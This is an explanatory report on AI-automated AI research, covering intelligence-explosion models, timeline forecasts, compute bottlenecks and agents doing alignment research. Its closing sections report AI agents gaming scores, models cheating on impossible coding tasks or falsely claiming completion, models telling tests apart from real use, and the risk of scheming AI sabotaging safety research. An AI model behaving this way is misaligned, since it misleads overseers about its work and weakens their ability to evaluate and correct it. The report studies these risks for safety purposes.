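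A higher return to research could also change the conclusion. The tripling of efficiency comes from a study of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Another estimate, which covers all the methods that go into a model, is that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled each year, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% from the poll. But research effort may now be growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again.

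Cunningham and colleagues consider c the best measured of the three factors, but it depends on the assumption that better methods and more computation are interchangeable. If some methods work only in very large models, a company that stops adding computing power will gain less from them than the formula implies. METR calls the whole calibration a first draft and says nobody can rule out a rapid, extended acceleration. A forecaster should therefore use the condition to decide what to measure, and treat the comparison of 9% with 15% as weak evidence that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

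### Why capability alone does not sustain the loop

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work AI gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power. In many models, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, which implies that enough first-year students could have invented OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model avoids this because extra copies of an AI can help with a task only once AI is capable of it.

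The loop needs AI both to do more research tasks and to become more efficient. For example, a company might have 100 researchers and enough chips to run AI that does the work of another 300. If the AI learns to do 99% of research tasks but becomes no more efficient, the company still has the equivalent of at most 400 researchers, because the AI is only spreading the same amount of work over more tasks.

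Suppose AI becomes so efficient that its labour is practically unlimited, but it can do only half of the tasks. People have to do the other half, which limits how much research the company can do. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another, the company can have the equivalent of at most about 590 researchers until AI can do more tasks.

Tadepalli derives a return for each part, which must exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself. The efficiency return divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff:

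0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The capability return uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes successfully 50% of the time. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of their growth to better software. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting capability return is 3.45, so efficiency is more likely to be the limit.

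Both figures are uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random sets of inputs from ranges that span the published evidence. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws, and only the return on efficiency fell short in 37%. The 49% depends on ranges that Tadepalli chose and on a model that leaves out some bottlenecks, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The most useful number to measure better is the rate of efficiency progress. One estimate has AI getting 3.2 times as efficient each year, and another only 1.09 times.

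This estimate of the capability return may be too high. It assumes that the time a person needs for a task determines whether AI can do it, and that METR's tasks resemble AI research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did days of engineering without help but chose poor experiments, which suggests that task length is not the only obstacle. A more direct estimate could use the ratings of 378 categories of work behind Anthropic's automation index, but the company has published only the totals.

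### When money and chips join the loop

The two calibrations so far hold computing power fixed. But better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and more research, and AI can also help design the chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes both this economic feedback and how research in one sector helps another. In its simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

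A singularity here means that the model's equations reach infinity at a finite date. The real economy would hit some limit first, so the result is best read as extremely rapid growth before that limit. The simulation also starts with a large step that no company has reported taking. In August 2026, Anthropic's index still showed no area of the company's research as fully automated.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the odds that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These estimates are based on judgement rather than measurement. The loops with better odds are also slower, because a company can change its software in an afternoon but needs years to build a chip factory.

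Improvements can spread between companies too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that an industry can amplify its own progress even when no company could do so alone. An assessor who tests each company separately might miss this.

### How long one turn of the loop takes

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that many growth models leave out the time an improvement takes to go round the feedback loop, which he calls the generation time. These growth models treat feedback as continuous, but a company has to design, train and test a new AI model before that model can help develop the next one.

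In one of Ord's examples, AI repeatedly doubles the speed of computers, including those it runs on. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year, then half a year, and so on. These times add up to 4 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. But if each round of improvement takes at least three months, at most four fit into a year, and no singularity is possible however much each round improves the AI.

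Ord expects generation times to have a minimum, since they range from seconds for changes to the software around a model, to months for pretraining, to decades for a new way of making chips. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so their gains will probably run out soon unless the slower parts also improve.

Burtsev reaches a similar limit by a different argument. Suppose each gain leads to two equally large gains in the next development cycle. The extra progress can then double at most about once per cycle, even if the company hires many more researchers.

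This makes a singularity less likely but does not make fast progress safe. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, each year would still bring a decade of progress. Ord also shows that we can't tell from a local measurement how far an explosion would go. Even if each ECI point raised research productivity by 30% today, the gains could stop a few points later.

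The models give different results mainly because they were built to answer different questions. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI helps enough, while Davidson and colleagues ask what would follow if AI already did all software research and growing output funded more research. Tadepalli asks whether past rates of progress would be enough without extra money or chips. A forecaster who expects full automation soon and no shortage of chips should take the six-year simulation seriously. One who expects people to keep doing some essential tasks should give more weight to the two calibrations. In either case, Ord's argument is a reason not to take the word "singularity" too literally.

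### Computing power for experiments

AI companies test new training methods by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs, and the other 90% on experiments and other training that did not feed directly into a public product. If AI produces 100 times as many ideas but the company has the same number of chips, it may have to delay testing most of them.

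How much this matters depends on whether research labour can replace computing power, for example by designing smaller experiments or stopping hopeless ones early. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra computing power, while if σ is 1 or above, labour alone can raise output without limit. The table applies the formula from Jones's model, with θ = 1 − 1/σ, to a company in which labour and computing power for experiments count equally. AI multiplies labour by 100, and computing power stays the same.

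| σ | Research output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.61 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 |

The evidence does not narrow this down much. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. According to Tadepalli, the estimates range from no substitution at all to easy substitution. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Researchers who model AI-driven growth usually set σ between 0.5 and 0.67, but they take those values from data on capital and labour in whole economies, which may be a poor guide to an AI company.

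One reason for the conflict is that nobody knows how large a useful experiment has to be. Suppose a company gets ten times as many chips, and its largest model also takes ten times as much computation. The company can run ten times as many experiments as before if small ones are still informative, but no more than before if each has to be a fixed fraction of the largest model's size. Computation for experiments can therefore look plentiful or scarce in the same company records, depending on which assumption is used, and the estimate of σ changes with that assumption. The records are also poor, since they often count all employees instead of researchers.

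Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and they attributed all but a factor of about 2.6 to changes whose benefit depends on scale. A company that tested only small models could have missed much of the value of these changes. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the gains depended on scale because researchers expected to have more chips each year and so looked for methods that suit large models. If chips became scarce, researchers might find more methods that work at small scale.

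A company could test this by randomly varying how much labour and computing power its teams get. Using AI agents as the extra labour would make the test cheaper. Asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both would be cheaper still. If either change alone would add 10% but both together would add 80%, a shortage of each input is limiting the gains from the other. But managers have no experience of 100 times as much labour, so their answers would be weak evidence about the largest changes in the table.

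### Which stages matter most

Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, so automating the rest of the coding will have less effect than speeding up the other stages of research. Suppose a new model takes 9 months: 1 month of coding, 2 of choosing and interpreting experiments, 3 of running them, and 3 of training and testing the final model. Instant coding would make the project only 1.13 times as fast. If better choices also halved the number of experiments, it would be 1.38 times as fast. If everything except the final training and testing were instant, it would still be only 3 times as fast.

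Choosing experiments well is especially valuable when computing power is scarce, because a higher success rate can make up for a shortage of chips. Evidence of AI's ability is also weakest at this stage of research, since Anthropic's test of research taste covered only small decisions.

Automating part of the training process also has limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity, so it can become at most twice as efficient. If training has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. The loop may speed up for a while and then stall until AI can improve the other step.

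Even a lasting acceleration could be narrow. AI may become much better at tasks with quick, clear feedback, such as making its own training cheaper, without improving as much at biology or running a company. Mathematics and software would benefit long before liver research did. Some narrow gains could still spread to other fields, for instance if AI discovered a way to learn new tasks from far fewer examples.

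### Why early results can mislead

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improvements to apples on a tree. AI agents pick quickly but reach only the lower branches. People are slower but can reach the top. The share of apples left is

λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

where λ is the share within the agents' reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are how fast each finds apples. The table assumes that agents can reach half of the apples and search ten times as fast for the same money.

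| Money spent | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 39% |
| 10 | 50% | 63% |
| 20 | 50% | 86% |

At first, the agents make improvements five times as fast as people, but they soon run out of improvements they can find. Anyone who projected the initial rate forward would wrongly predict a lasting fivefold speed-up.

Some results from early 2026 fit this pattern. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent improve the training of a small language model. In two days, it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by about 11%. Most were adjustments to settings. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, participants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. Two of the contributions made with AI saved about 1% each, while Muon, a new training method devised by people,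 saved 21%. The AI contributions came later, when easy savings were scarcer, so the comparison is not quite fair.

Cunningham and Shetty estimate that, as of March 2026, the agents contribute between a week and a month of professional work to such a problem. Running the same agent again does not add the same amount. Pretraining may be harder for agents than these small problems, because finding out whether a change works at full scale takes a long and expensive run.

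A better model can find improvements that the previous one couldn't, so its release brings another burst of progress. If companies release models every few months, a series of short bursts can look like steady acceleration. The loop sustains itself only if each burst improves the next model enough to make the following burst larger. That depends on how many improvements are just beyond each model's ability, which nobody knows in advance.

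An AI company could test for a self-sustaining loop by having one model improve a piece of training code until it stops finding gains, then giving the resulting code to the next model. If each new model found larger gains than the last, that would be good evidence for such a loop. Anthropic's test in which Claude made training code 52 times as fast cannot show this, because every model starts with fresh code that still has the easy gains in it.

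## From faster research to dates

A forecaster needs to know when a speed-up begins to turn it into a date. AI that makes research ten times as fast doesn't shorten the years of work that people finish before it arrives.

### Dividing only the remaining work

Suppose a technology would take ten years to develop at the old pace. Dividing ten years by a tenfold speed-up gives one year, but that is right only if the speed-up is there from the first day. If the work would take W years at the old pace, and a speed-up of k arrives after t years, then

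total time = t + (W − t) / k

If AI makes the research ten times as fast five years into the ten-year path, the remaining five years of work take six months, and the technology arrives after 5.5 years. If the same speed-up comes at year eight, the remaining two years of work take 0.2 years, and the technology arrives after 8.2 years.

The timing of the speed-up usually matters more than its size. In the halfway case, a hundredfold speed-up instead of a tenfold one would bring the date forward by only another five months, while getting the tenfold speed-up a year sooner would bring it forward by about eleven months.

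Research speeds up in steps as AI takes over one stage after another. Suppose a project needs ten years of work at the old pace. It runs at that pace for three years, then twice as fast for two years once AI does the coding and analysis, then ten times as fast. The first five years cover 3 + 4 = 7 years of work, and the remaining three years of work take 0.3 years, so the project takes 5.3 years. If one of those remaining three years is a wait that can't be shortened, the project takes 6.2 years. For each period, a forecaster needs to estimate how much the whole project speeds up, not just its fastest stage.

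### Milestones for AI research

Forecasters watch for milestones to judge when the pace of research will change. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines several for AI research. OpenAI sets out its own in *Research acceleration* (2026). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) offers a date. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Clark also gives his own forecast in *Automating AI Research* (2026).

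| Milestone | Definition | Date | Basis or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research intern (OpenAI) | Does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Claimed in September 2026 | OpenAI's own measurements |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | The leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Two forecasters' medians in April 2026 were mid-2028 and mid-2030 | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible |
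| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | Advances AI research under human supervision | March 2028 | A company target |
| Automated projects (Chan and colleagues) | AI does research projects that last months | Mid-2028 | "Tentative extrapolations" of recent trends |
| AI research without people (Clark) | AI could plausibly build its own successor unaided | More than 60% likely by the end of 2028 | Clark's judgement from public information |

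These close dates refer to very different milestones. OpenAI could meet its March 2028 target with a system whose supervisors still choose every project, which would fall well short of Clark's milestone.

### How a coding speed-up becomes a date

The AI Futures Project originally estimated when the automated coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons. Nobody knows how long a horizon such a system would need, or whether each doubling will take less time than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing a single parameter for the horizon's growth could move the project's date from 2028 to 2049.

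In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other methods. One extrapolates company revenue, and the other, which it prefers, uses the speed-up that AI gives software engineers. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so the method subtracts 1 and assumes that the remaining gain grows exponentially:

months to milestone = doubling time × log₂[(speed-up needed − 1) / (speed-up now − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that AI now makes coding twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. By these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The table changes one of his estimates at a time, with August 2026 as the starting date.

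| Change | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| AI now makes coding 1.2 times as fast | 33 | May 2029 |
| AI now makes coding 4 times as fast | 13 | September 2027 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| An automated coder needs a speed-up of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The 1.2 figure is near the top of the results from METR's second trial, and the 4 comes from Anthropic's staff poll. Using one instead of the other moves the date by 20 months, so part of the disagreement about the future is about how much AI helps today, which better measurements could settle now.

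All three methods give similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. But the results are not independent, because the same people chose the parameters for each method. They acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

By December 2025, changes to the AI Futures Project's model had made its forecast for full coding automation three to five years later. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo then moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, because time horizons had grown faster than they expected. Kokotajlo had also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone moves his date about six months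 earlier.

The August update made the dates slightly earlier again, but the range is still wide. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

### Research taste after coding

In the AI Futures Project's model, an automated coder lets a company carry out experiments faster until computing power limits how many it can run. After that, most of the gain has to come from research taste, which raises the value of each experiment. The next milestone in automating AI research is therefore a "superhuman AI researcher", whose taste matches the best human researcher's.

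The time between the two milestones depends on how good AI's research taste already is when coding is automated, how quickly it improves, and how much a shortage of computing power slows the company. The project's August update cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" at research taste. Lifland responded by assuming faster improvement. But the testers could verify the answers to the tasks, so the results provide little evidence about choices that take years to prove right or wrong.

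Another change in August led to forecasts of slower progress. The model now includes the time a company needs to train a new AI system before benefiting from better methods, which lowers the chance of a very rapid acceleration.

### OpenAI's deadlines and the mid-2028 extrapolation

OpenAI's Sam Altman set the deadlines for the research intern and the automated researcher in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The company says it met the intern deadline. This is some evidence that it will meet the second, but OpenAI defined the intern and judged whether it had built one.

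OpenAI's own data show that much research work is not yet automated. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. In mid-August, agents did 3.1 workdays of activity for every human workday, but eWeek points out that this measures how much work OpenAI delegates to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

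A rough extrapolation can produce a date like Chan and colleagues' mid-2028. In spring 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A three-month project takes about 500 working hours, or five doublings from 16 hours. If horizons keep doubling every four months, AI will reach 500 hours around the end of 2027. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it will get there in early 2029.

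But these horizons are measured at a success rate of only 50%, and a company can't hand over its research to a system that fails at half its projects. METR's tasks also have clearer goals than most research. Chan and colleagues themselves note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

They also estimate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if the returns to research stayed at the levels found in past data and no other bottleneck appeared. Even on these assumptions, a forecaster should not apply the tenfold speed-up from the day of full automation.

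### What panels of forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports much later dates for a harder milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert's date is 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, say 2047.

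Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the median expert gives only an 80% chance of that. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore closer to 40% than 50%. An automated coder in 2028 would not contradict these forecasts, since it might still do legal or management work poorly.

A pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to estimate the chance that, before 2029, some two-year period would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which counts both more computing power and more efficient methods. For example, if a model uses twice the computation and its methods need half as much for the same result, effective compute has increased fourfold.

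| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of the acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms people at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues say that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% under this condition. METR's figures show that only the superforecasters changed their estimates much. Both groups thought a threefold acceleration by 2029 was unlikely, even with AI that good at research.

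The survey is small and dates from August 2025, before most of the progress described above. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027, so the survey's deadline is now close. METR later estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, which is less than threefold, but it used a different measure and baseline.

Bengio and colleagues also present four scenarios from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and treat all of them as plausible. The scenarios range from a halt in progress to AI that matches people at most cognitive work by 2030. In the scenario where rapid progress continues, AI does many month-long professional tasks by 2030. Chan and colleagues give an earlier date, but for shorter projects.

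### A date for a new medicine

None of these dates is a forecast of when a drug will be available to patients. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technological progress, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

Demis Hassabis says an average drug takes ten years, and Hebenstreit and colleagues say it takes five to six years to reach a preclinical candidate. From these figures, a project that starts in March 2028 would spend roughly 5.5 years on discovery and 4.5 on everything after it. The table also includes a case in which discovery takes 18 months, as one company reported.

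| Discovery takes | Whole project | Drug available |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 years | 10 years | March 2038 |
| 18 months | 6 years | March 2034 |
| No time | 4.5 years | September 2032 |

Cutting discovery time by almost three-quarters makes the whole project only 1.7 times as fast. Faster discovery does not speed up a drug that is already in trials in 2028. The split between discovery and the later stages is uncertain, so a forecaster should instead use trial and approval times for the disease in question. For example, a drug for liver scarring may need long trials because scars change slowly.

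Approval also delays medical products that need no laboratory discovery. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems which match doctors' diagnostic accuracy in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training.

AI could still deliver medicines much sooner by choosing better candidates. Suppose researchers test drugs for a disease one after another, each trial takes five years, and one drug in five works. The first success takes 25 years on average. If two in five work, it takes 12.5 years, even though each trial still takes five.

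### What should move a date

A forecaster should write down in advance what they expect to see before the predicted outcome. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticises Anthropic for giving no such intermediate predictions, and puts the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. The table lists informative observations for each stage.

| Stage | Move the date earlier if | Move it later if |
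|---|---|---|
| Literature review | AI reliably finds out whether anyone has already tried an experiment | Misread sources keep sending projects in the wrong direction |
| Hypothesis | AI's choices lead to better results than researchers' choices in a blind test | New models stop improving at choosing the next step |
| Experimental design | Agents answer unpublished research questions to the satisfaction of the experts who posed them | Agents still drop good ideas after tests that are too small |
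| Execution | Day-long tasks rarely need human help, and small experiments predict what works in large models | Researchers wait longer for chips, or training runs take longer |
| Checking | People and AI review results as fast as AI produces them | Unchecked work piles up |
| Clinical trials | Regulators accept early measurements that reliably predict patients' health | Drugs chosen with AI fail as often as others |

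Forecasters should change their dates only when they observe something they did not already expect. In METR's pilot survey, high scores on a benchmark of day-long research tasks would hardly have changed anyone's estimate, because many participants already expected AI to achieve such scores by 2027. News about AI's coding ability also matters less as AI takes over the remaining coding work.

### Counting a speed-up twice

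The trends that forecasters extrapolate already include AI's contribution to research. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it does so partly because researchers use AI. A forecaster who calculates that a milestone is 20 months away, then halves this because AI doubles the speed of research, has counted the same contribution twice. Only a speed-up beyond the one already in the trend should shorten the 20-month estimate.

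The AI Futures Project corrected a similar flaw in August. Its model had treated present progress as no faster than it would be without AI, and so overestimated how much capability each improvement in methods or computing power brings. Applying that overestimate to a future in which AI does speed up research made the predicted dates too early.

Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. Clark co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, which relies on data from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR. His forecast and theirs should not count as two independent forecasts.

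### Treating a conditional date as a prediction

The AI Futures Project now states that its dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible. Suppose a forecaster accepts a median of mid-2028 for an automated coder under that assumption, but sees a 30% chance that governments or companies slow development enough to miss that date. The chance of an automated coder by mid-2028 is then 70% of 50%, or 35%.

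Companies have already slowed some of their work. For two weeks in summer 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on the models it was about to release. But a restriction may delay progress for less time than it lasts. When OpenAI tightened its rules for working with its Astra model in August, the computing power used for Astra fell by 59% in a week in the training that OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved to other models, and the increase there offset about 85% of the fall.

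## Safety: which research to automate first and when to trust it

One way to make faster research safer is differential acceleration, which means speeding up protective research more than the research that creates the danger.

Suppose a dangerous technology is 5 years away, and the protection against it needs 6 years of work.

| | Danger arrives after | Protection arrives after | Protection is |
|---|---|---|---|
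| No speed-up | 5 years | 6 years | 1 year late |
| Both twice as fast | 2.5 years | 3 years | half a year late |
| Only protection twice as fast | 5 years | 3 years | 2 years early |
| Both twice as fast, but protection includes 2 years of fixed waiting | 2.5 years | 4 years | 1.5 years late |

Making everything twice as fast halves the time people are exposed to the danger, but protection still arrives second. To arrive first, protection has to speed up more than 1.2 times as much as the danger (6 / 5 = 1.2). In the last row, part of the work on protection can't be sped up, as when a vaccine trial has to follow its patients, so speeding up everything else makes protection arrive even later relative to the danger. If everything else were ten times as fast, protection would arrive 1.9 years after the danger.

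*Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* points out that much AI safety research is ordinary software engineering, such as writing and debugging code. A better coding agent therefore usually speeds up both safety research and research on more powerful models. A funder who wants safety research to gain ground has to give it extra support, such as paying for its computing time.

*The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* argues that as automation makes projects easier, their value should count for more in deciding what to build first, because differences in value will outlast the difficulty. For example, it matters whether methods for understanding AI systems arrive before those systems become more autonomous. But many projects have both safety benefits and risks. A method that makes a model follow instructions better makes it safer with most users, but also more useful to someone with bad intentions.

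Speeding up research in general also leaves people less time to react. Suppose a warning sign appears a year before the danger. If research becomes ten times as fast, the sign appears only five weeks before. A government that needs six months to pass a rule would have been in time before the speedup, but would now be almost five months late. Anthropic expects that if AI progress doesn't stall, it will leave "far less room for preparation". Bengio and colleagues say testing is also getting harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until after release.

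### Agents that do alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *AI for AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith calls for putting the most capable AI systems to work on safety. He worries that AI will speed up work on AI capabilities while alignment still depends on a small number of slow humans. Two studies from Anthropic show how much alignment research agents can already take over.

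In the first, from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. This stands in for the problem of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A small model judged which of two chatbot answers was better, often wrongly, and a larger model had to learn from those judgements. The score was

share of gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

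where the ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time has recovered half of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings and code. People chose the problem and the scoring rule, and gave each agent a different rough direction to explore. Agents without assigned directions soon settled on the same few ideas and did worse.

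The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would have spent 112 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its second study, their time would have cost about $16,800, excluding computing. So the agents got a much better result for roughly the same money.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked only on mathematics. Wen and colleagues tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It had recovered 78% of the gap in the small models, but in this test it gained 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. They did not test the 97% method at that scale. They suspect that they set up the production test poorly, but they also note that agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the data and models the agents started with.

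Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. In the mathematics data, for instance, the most common answer was often right, so they used it and ignored the weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

The second study covers problems closer to those of deployed systems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents reduce ten known failures in small AI models, including deception, caving in to a user's false belief, and obeying disguised requests for harmful help. For each failure, the work went as follows:

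1. Four agents reviewed the literature and wrote a shared survey.
2. Five others, running Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A separate AI model checked that the code followed the rules and matched the paper.
4. The code trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. Software then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and rejected it if the model had become significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.
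5. The agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score was the geometric mean of the progress towards a perfect score on each benchmark. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another scores √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%. If it closes 80% and 0%, it scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving on only one benchmark.

The best method for each of the ten failures scored between 26% (caving in to false beliefs) and 96% (exploiting loopholes in a goal). Each of these methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

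For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average and at a cost of about $4 an hour per agent in model fees. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore treat this as evidence for a division of labour in which people build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them.

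Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. This seems to conflict with the April study, where assigned directions helped. The August agents used a newer model and began with a survey of the literature, which may have given them directions of their own.

Chen and colleagues also used a weaker model to train a stronger one, the arrangement that matters most if each AI system helps build the next. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the early version had already received some of that training, and the comparison covers only the ten failures.

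Nobody has tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The method also relies on fast feedback. In 48 hours, an agent can complete at most 96 half-hour training runs, but it can test only one idea if the failure shows up only after two days of continuous work. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability as the remaining failures get harder to observe.

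### Why safety research is harder to hand over

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Both studies avoided most of this difficulty by choosing problems where results could be scored. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people can evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from AI safety |
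|---|---|---|
| Raising a number | Checking whether a fixed measure improved | Making a model deceive users less often on a benchmark |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out whether an audit can detect a model's hidden objectives |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Judging whether all the evidence together shows that a new model is safe |

People have a good record of settling questions in normal science and a poor one in conceptual research, where experts can disagree for decades. Carlsmith therefore proposes automating experimental safety research first, then using large amounts of it to improve how people evaluate the rest. For example, physicists who don't know string theory could try to reproduce a recent result in that field with help from an AI system that has never seen the result. If they succeeded, the same method might help people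 judge safety research they could not evaluate alone.

He sees three main ways to fail. People may be unable to evaluate the work. The AI may be scheming, that is, secretly pursuing power or other goals of its own, and could then sabotage research or withhold its best ideas. Or developers may give the work too little time, computing power or staff.

The sceptics' case holds even if AI agents aren't scheming. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that honest agents could still convince people that a dangerous system is safe. The researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, expect AI's mistakes to be harder to spot than human ones, partly because developers train AI on human approval, which removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

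Agents also make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Current models already misreport their work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of cases to have finished. People can catch these cases because the code doesn't work, but they have no such test for a wrong judgement about what an experiment implies for safety.

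Even correct studies can together support a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten studies examine a dangerous model, and each has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. But if all ten rely on one assumption about how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false and hides the danger from every study, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 1 in 10. Running a hundred more studies of the same kind would not bring that chance below 1 in 10. Agents that have the same training are especially likely to share assumptions, so many automated studies can provide much less evidence than they seem to.

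In most fields, later work exposes such errors. If the liver team wrongly concludes that its drug works, a clinical trial will probably reveal this before many patients take it. But a developer that wrongly concludes that a powerful AI system is safe may discover the error only after releasing the system, when the harm could be irreversible.

An AI used for safety research can also have the fault it is used to study. A model that tends to tell people what they want to hear may do so when it reports on whether its successor is honest. Errors can accumulate if each model helps to approve the next. If ten assessments in a row each have an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%.

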